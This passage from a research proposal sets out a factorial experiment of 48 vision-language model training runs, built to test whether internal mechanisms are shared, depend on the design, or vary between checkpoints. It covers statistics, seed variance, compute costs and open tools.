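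The conflict test applies to versions 2, 3 and 5. Version 2 is the most informative about depth alone, because the input and the deeper entries carry identical features. If the model's output follows the input features in version 2 but the deeper ones in version 3, the deeper entries control the output in version 3 because their features are sharper. Repeating versions 3 and 5 with Vicuna 13B, on one dataset with three seeds, would add six runs and test the effect of backbone size.

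The released LLaVA-1.5 and original DeepStack models are already close to versions 1 and 3, since they share an encoder, backbone and training data. Running Steinberg and Gal's removal on that pair would be an easy first test. The prompts should leave out the text-recognition output that both models normally receive on TextVQA, so that the models have to read the words from the image.

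## How to build a set of models for testing mechanisms

Most of the tests proposed so far compare two or three models, and each test would need its own controls. A single set of models built for this purpose could be used for many of these tests if it included every combination of a few design choices, with each combination trained more than once.

### Sixteen designs with three runs each

Here is one such set, with two settings for each of four choices:

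| Choice | First setting (−1) | Second setting (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder (E) | CLIP ViT-L | DINOv2 ViT-L |
| Language backbone (B) | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Connector (C) | average pooling | attention pooling |
| Encoder training (T) | frozen | trained |

Both encoders can take 336-pixel images and cut them into 576 patches, and both connectors reduce these to 144 visual tokens, so image size, patch grid and token count are the same in all 16 designs. The connectors differ in that average pooling ties each visual token to one region of the image, while attention pooling does not.

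Comparing backbones tests whether the counting handover comes from Qwen's text training. The encoders differ in both training objective and training images, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Text reading is a poor task for this set because VLMs with DINOv2 can barely read. Recognising objects, judging spatial relations and counting dots are safer tasks. The list includes encoder training because freezing the pretrained parts reversed the ranking of two architectures in Idefics2.

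Every model should have the same instruction data, number of weight updates and prompt format. Any encoder that is trained should use Cambrian-1's learning rate of 0.00001, because Prismatic's higher rate may have damaged CLIP's spatial features. A pilot run should check that attention pooling gets enough training to learn the layout of an image.

### A model for the measurements

Suppose y is the restoration score from patching the question tokens on a spatial-relations task. For each training run, the score is

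$$y=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}x_ix_j+\sum_{i<j<k}\beta_{ijk}x_ix_jx_k+\beta_{EBCT}\,x_Ex_Bx_Cx_T+\varepsilon$$

Each x is −1 or +1, depending on the setting of that choice, and i, j and k run over E, B, C and T. The terms are:

- β₀ is the average score over all 16 designs.
- βᵢ is a main effect. Switching choice i from −1 to +1 changes the score by 2βᵢ on average.
- βᵢⱼ is a two-way interaction, and 4βᵢⱼ equals the difference between differences used for Prismatic and Idefics2, averaged over the other two choices.
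- βᵢⱼₖ and β_EBCT are interactions among three and four choices, which are usually small but need not be.
- ε is what separates one run from the average of all possible runs with the same design. It includes seed variation and the error from testing on a limited number of images.

With 48 runs and 16 coefficients, 32 degrees of freedom remain for estimating the size of ε. If ε has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two settings has a standard error of 0.29s, because each setting has 24 runs. A two-way interaction, measured as a difference between differences, has a standard error of 0.58s, compared with 2s when estimated from four single runs. Splitting the same 48 runs between a baseline and four single changes would give a standard error of about 0.46s for each change and no information about interactions.

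Two problems can still produce false effects. First, a restoration score has a practical ceiling near 1, so if two choices each raise it from 0.5 to 0.9, their combined gain can't equal the sum of the two, and the shortfall will appear in the formula as an interaction. Repeating the analysis on logits helps to catch this. Second, the formula has 15 effects for each mechanism measure, so six measures give 90 tests, and about four or five would pass a 5% threshold by chance.

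*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* used a stricter threshold in a similar analysis of older image-text models, each pretrained ten times. Only one of five tests found a difference between the models that process images and text in one stream and a model that uses two. All five tests found differences when the individual models were compared. Three of those models differed only in their embedding layer, the part that prepares words and image regions for the network. The paper also swapped the embedding layers of a one-stream and a two-stream model, and neither layer was better in both. This hints at an interaction between the embedding layer and the number of streams, although the swapped models had only one run each.

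### What a new seed changes

A random seed can set the connector's initial weights, the order of the training examples, or both. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of language model evaluation, measures the variation from initialization and data order separately. It also proposes estimating noise from the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute.

In the 48-run set, each seed should change both the initial weights and the data order, but it is easy to vary less than intended. Liu and Wu trained their modified LLaVA-1.5 with three seeds, but because of a configuration error, the seed did not change the data order. Their runs therefore differed only in initialization, and only about 3% of the model's parameters were trainable. Even so, scores on the Chinese version of MMBench ranged from 69.7 to 71.1, while POPE scores stayed within 0.2 points of each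 other.

In other recent work, the effect of the seed varies widely by task. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs of a 9B Qwen model had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, averaged over 14 benchmarks. Averages can hide much larger changes. Three runs of *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026), a model that answers questions about musical performances, scored 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1%. Most of the variation came from comparison questions, on which one run scored about 76% and another 100%. The three runs had almost identical final losses despite these differences. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts VLMs to object detection, reports a standard deviation averaging 28% of the mean score across eight datasets.

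Three seeds also leave wide intervals. The reinforcement-learning paper reports that its new method beat the old one by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points with three matching seeds, but the 95% interval for the average gain runs from 1.64 to 4.65 points. Testing one finished model on more questions can't reduce this uncertainty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model on the same data with new seeds and found that variation between runs was roughly twice the usual sampling error.

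These results are all about scores, and the most detailed evidence about mechanisms comes from text-only models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 types of small transformer, most of them 50 times, starting each run from different random weights. For each attention head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run, then averaged that similarity over runs. In one eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually 40 to 80% of the way through the model.

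That is a worry for VLM research because many of the heads that appear to matter for vision are in the middle layers. But Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which every head adds its output, was much more stable than the heads. Patching all the activations at a group of tokens is therefore a better way to compare runs than looking for a particular head. They also found that AdamW, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more stable than Adam did, with almost no change in the models' predictions, so all 48 runs should use the same optimizer.

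VLM runs will probably differ less than these models did, because the backbone is already pretrained and only the connector starts from random weights. But an accident of Vicuna's original training would appear in all 24 Vicuna models and could look like a property of the backbone choice. Checking for that requires backbones pretrained with different seeds. Pythia, a family of small language models, has nine seeds at each of several sizes up to 410 million parameters, so a researcher could build a tiny VLM on each of the nine 410-million-parameter models with little compute.

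### What the experiment costs

Training a 7B Prismatic model takes less than 9 hours on eight A100 GPUs, according to Karamcheti and colleagues. That is about 72 GPU-hours per run, or 3,456 for all 48 runs. Designs with a trained encoder will take somewhat more compute, though a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder is small compared with a 7-billion-parameter backbone. A second pass through the data would roughly double the total.

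The Prismatic figure is for one-stage training. Adding a first stage that trains only the connector would produce the checkpoint with an unchanged backbone, which serves as a control. It would also increase the compute for each run by about 25 to 33%, since Karamcheti and colleagues saved 20 to 25% by dropping this stage. The encoder is frozen during this stage in every design, so each frozen-encoder run can share its first stage with the matching trained-encoder run. This reduces the number of first stages to 24 and brings the total to roughly 3,900 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The two runs in each pair are then no longer independent, so the statistical model needs an extra term for their shared first stage.

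A *half-fraction* trains only eight of the 16 designs, those for which

$$x_E\,x_B\,x_C\,x_T=1$$

With three seeds, this takes 24 runs and 1,728 GPU-hours. Multiplying both sides by x_C x_T gives x_E x_B = x_C x_T, because each x squared is 1. The encoder-by-backbone interaction and the connector-by-training interaction therefore have the same sign in every run, and no analysis can tell them apart. The same happens with the other two pairs:

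- Encoder by connector is indistinguishable from backbone by training.
- Encoder by training is indistinguishable from backbone by connector.

The experiment estimates only the sum of each pair of interactions. If one interaction raises the score and the other lowers it by the same amount, the sum is zero and the experiment detects neither. The estimate of each main effect also includes a three-way interaction.

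This is a serious drawback here because interactions with encoder training are among the most likely to be large. Training all 16 designs with two seeds instead of three takes 2,304 GPU-hours and lets you estimate every interaction separately. The half-fraction makes more sense as a first stage, with the other eight designs trained later if any pair of interactions looks large.

Analysing the models takes less compute than training them. Patching 100 image pairs at three groups of tokens in each of 32 layers takes 9,600 forward passes. Sheta and colleagues measured about 0.3 seconds per image for LLaVA-1.5 on a single A40 GPU, including the time to save its activations. At that speed, one task would take less than an hour per model and about 38 hours for all 48. The final weights alone take up around 0.7 terabytes, so storage needs planning.

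### Comparing mechanisms across backbones

Vicuna and Qwen2.5-7B have different numbers of layers and heads, so researchers can't match their components by layer and head number. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond. They can have the same function, a similar position, a similar time of appearance in training, similar relations to other components, or a similar place in weight or activation space. Trott argues that only the first is strictly necessary.

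In Trott's test, heads that attend to the previous word appeared at around the same point in training across nine seeds of four Pythia models. Their positions varied more, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Under a rule that required matching layers, these would have counted as different mechanisms.

We should therefore mainly compare causal roles across the 48 runs, because the same patch, such as replacing everything at the question tokens, has a clear meaning in both backbones. Relative depth can then roughly indicate where each step happens, since Bali and colleagues found that heads from models of different sizes grouped by relative depth. The order of steps is often easier to compare. For example, the question tokens may receive the relation before the last token does in both backbones, even if these steps happen at different depths.

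A stricter test is to transfer an intervention from one model to another. There are several ways to do this, from weakest to strongest:

1. Choose the token group, relative depth and procedure on one model, then apply them to the others without further tuning.
2. Find a direction in one Vicuna model, such as the one that marks an object as relevant, and add it in another Vicuna model with a different encoder or connector.
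3. Carry a direction from Vicuna to Qwen, which requires a learned map because their activation vectors have different lengths.

The map in the last test could itself create the apparent match between models. It should be fitted on ordinary text and tested on visual concepts not used in the fitting, alongside a control map fitted on mismatched text. If the second test fails, the mechanism may still be shared, because training could have rotated the direction that encodes it. Similarly, adversarial images rarely transferred between VLMs, even when the models shared components.

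### Matching models on accuracy

If one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another 40%, patching may reveal a mechanism only in the first, simply because the second rarely does the task. This will matter when choosing encoders. In Krojer and colleagues' grid, for example, the models with DINOv2 wrote much worse captions than the others. A natural response is to compare models of similar accuracy.

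However, matching models on accuracy can create a difference that wasn't there. Suppose a model's accuracy is the sum of the quality of its image features and the strength of its text-mediated route. Feature quality is 3 with CLIP and 1 with DINOv2. Route strength is 1 or 3, depending only on the seed. An experimenter who keeps only models with an accuracy of 4 will keep the CLIP models with a weak route and the DINOv2 models with a strong one. DINOv2 will then appear to strengthen the route, although the encoder has no effect on it.

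Stopping the better models early replaces a difference in accuracy with a difference in training length. Comparing models only on questions they all answer correctly is usually safer, but it favours easy questions. If 48 models each answered 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes were independent, they would all be right on only about one question in 45,000. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the overlap would be much larger, but it would still be mostly the easiest questions, which a model may handle differently from hard ones.

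Researchers can limit the bias by designing a task that nearly every model does well on, such as one with large coloured shapes, and by using pilot models outside the 48 to choose the questions. They should then report the analysis twice, once for the common questions and once for all the questions that each model answers correctly. If the two versions differ, the result depends on the matching.

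### A rule for classifying mechanisms

The experimenter should fix the cut-offs before looking at the results. For a restoration score, the mechanism might count as present at 0.5 or above and absent at 0.2 or below, with 0.2 as the smallest difference between designs that matters. The rule then has five steps:

1. If the models of a design perform near chance, a low score from that design counts as missing evidence.
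2. If the mechanism is present in some runs of a design and absent in others, it is *checkpoint-specific*.
3. If runs of the same design agree, and the 95% interval for a main effect or interaction lies wholly beyond 0.2 in either direction, the mechanism is *design-dependent*.
4. If it is present in every run of every design, and the intervals for all the effects lie between −0.2 and 0.2, it is *shared*.
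5. Anything else is *undetermined*.

The table applies the rule to invented scores. Each row compares two designs that differ in one choice, with three seeds each:

| Hypothetical mechanism | Choice varied | First setting | Second setting | Difference (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations pass through question tokens | backbone | 0.81, 0.78, 0.83 | 0.79, 0.84, 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.06 | shared |
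| Recognition passes through question tokens | encoder training | 0.12, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.71, 0.66, 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.69 | design-dependent |
| One direction marks relevant objects | connector | 0.75, 0.11, 0.70 | 0.09, 0.68, 0.73 | −0.83 to 0.79 | checkpoint-specific |
| Counts pass to the last token | backbone | 0.45, 0.62, 0.38 | 0.66, 0.50, 0.74 | −0.13 to 0.43 | undetermined |
| Words pass through question tokens | encoder | 0.76, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.06 (accuracy at chance) | −0.78 to −0.70 | undetermined |

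In the third row, the two settings have almost the same average, which hides the fact that the mechanism appears with some seeds and not others. With only one run per setting, the values from the first seeds (0.75 and 0.09) would have suggested a strong effect of the connector. The fourth row needs more runs. If the variation between seeds stayed the same, 12 runs per setting would narrow the interval to about 0.1 either side of the difference. More runs wouldn't help with the last row, which needs an easier reading task or a different encoder.

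"Shared" in the first row covers only two designs, and three seeds are weak evidence about any single design. A mechanism that fails to form in one run out of five would appear in all three runs 51% of the time. But if a mechanism appears in all 48 runs of the full set, and the chance of failure is the same in every design, that chance is probably below about 6%.

### Open code and tools

Besides Prismatic and Cambrian-1, an experimenter could build on three newer open projects: Molmo, a VLM family from the Allen Institute for AI; nanoVLM, a small training codebase from Hugging Face; and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a more recent relative of LLaVA. For the analysis, VLM-Lens (Sheta and colleagues) works with whole VLMs, and *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides tools for vision encoders.

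| Resource | Useful for | Main limitation here |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | training and evaluation code, public data, all 49 finished models | one run per setting |
| Cambrian-1 | code, instruction data, results for many encoders | one run per setting in the main comparisons |
| Molmo | open data, including long image captions | finished models rather than a crossed set |
| nanoVLM | quick trials of new code | models far smaller than 7B |
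| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | code and data for a more current recipe | one main recipe |
| VLM-Lens | saving activations from 16 base VLMs and their variants | no built-in circuit discovery |
| Prisma | interventions on more than 75 image and video encoders | covers the encoder only |

Prismatic is the most natural starting point because its code already lets users swap encoders, backbones and training stages. It would still need the two pooling connectors and a seed setting that controls both the initial weights and the data order.

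The VLM releases are mostly finished models, so an experimenter who wants to know when a mechanism forms should save checkpoints during training. Saving ten per run would take about 7 terabytes. Prisma includes small vision transformers with one to four layers, each with several training checkpoints. These are useful for testing an analysis before applying it to the full set.

VLM-Lens can save activations from any layer, and adding support for a new model takes one new class. Its built-in analysis doesn't go beyond probing, so the experimenter would have to write the patching code. Prisma supports interventions, and Joseph and colleagues also released more than 80 sparse autoencoders. The ones for images cover base-size CLIP and DINO encoders, but this experiment uses the larger ViT-L, so the experimenter would have to train new ones. An autoencoder trained on the frozen CLIP could then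 be used to measure how much each trained copy has changed, based on how much worse the autoencoder reconstructs that copy's activations.
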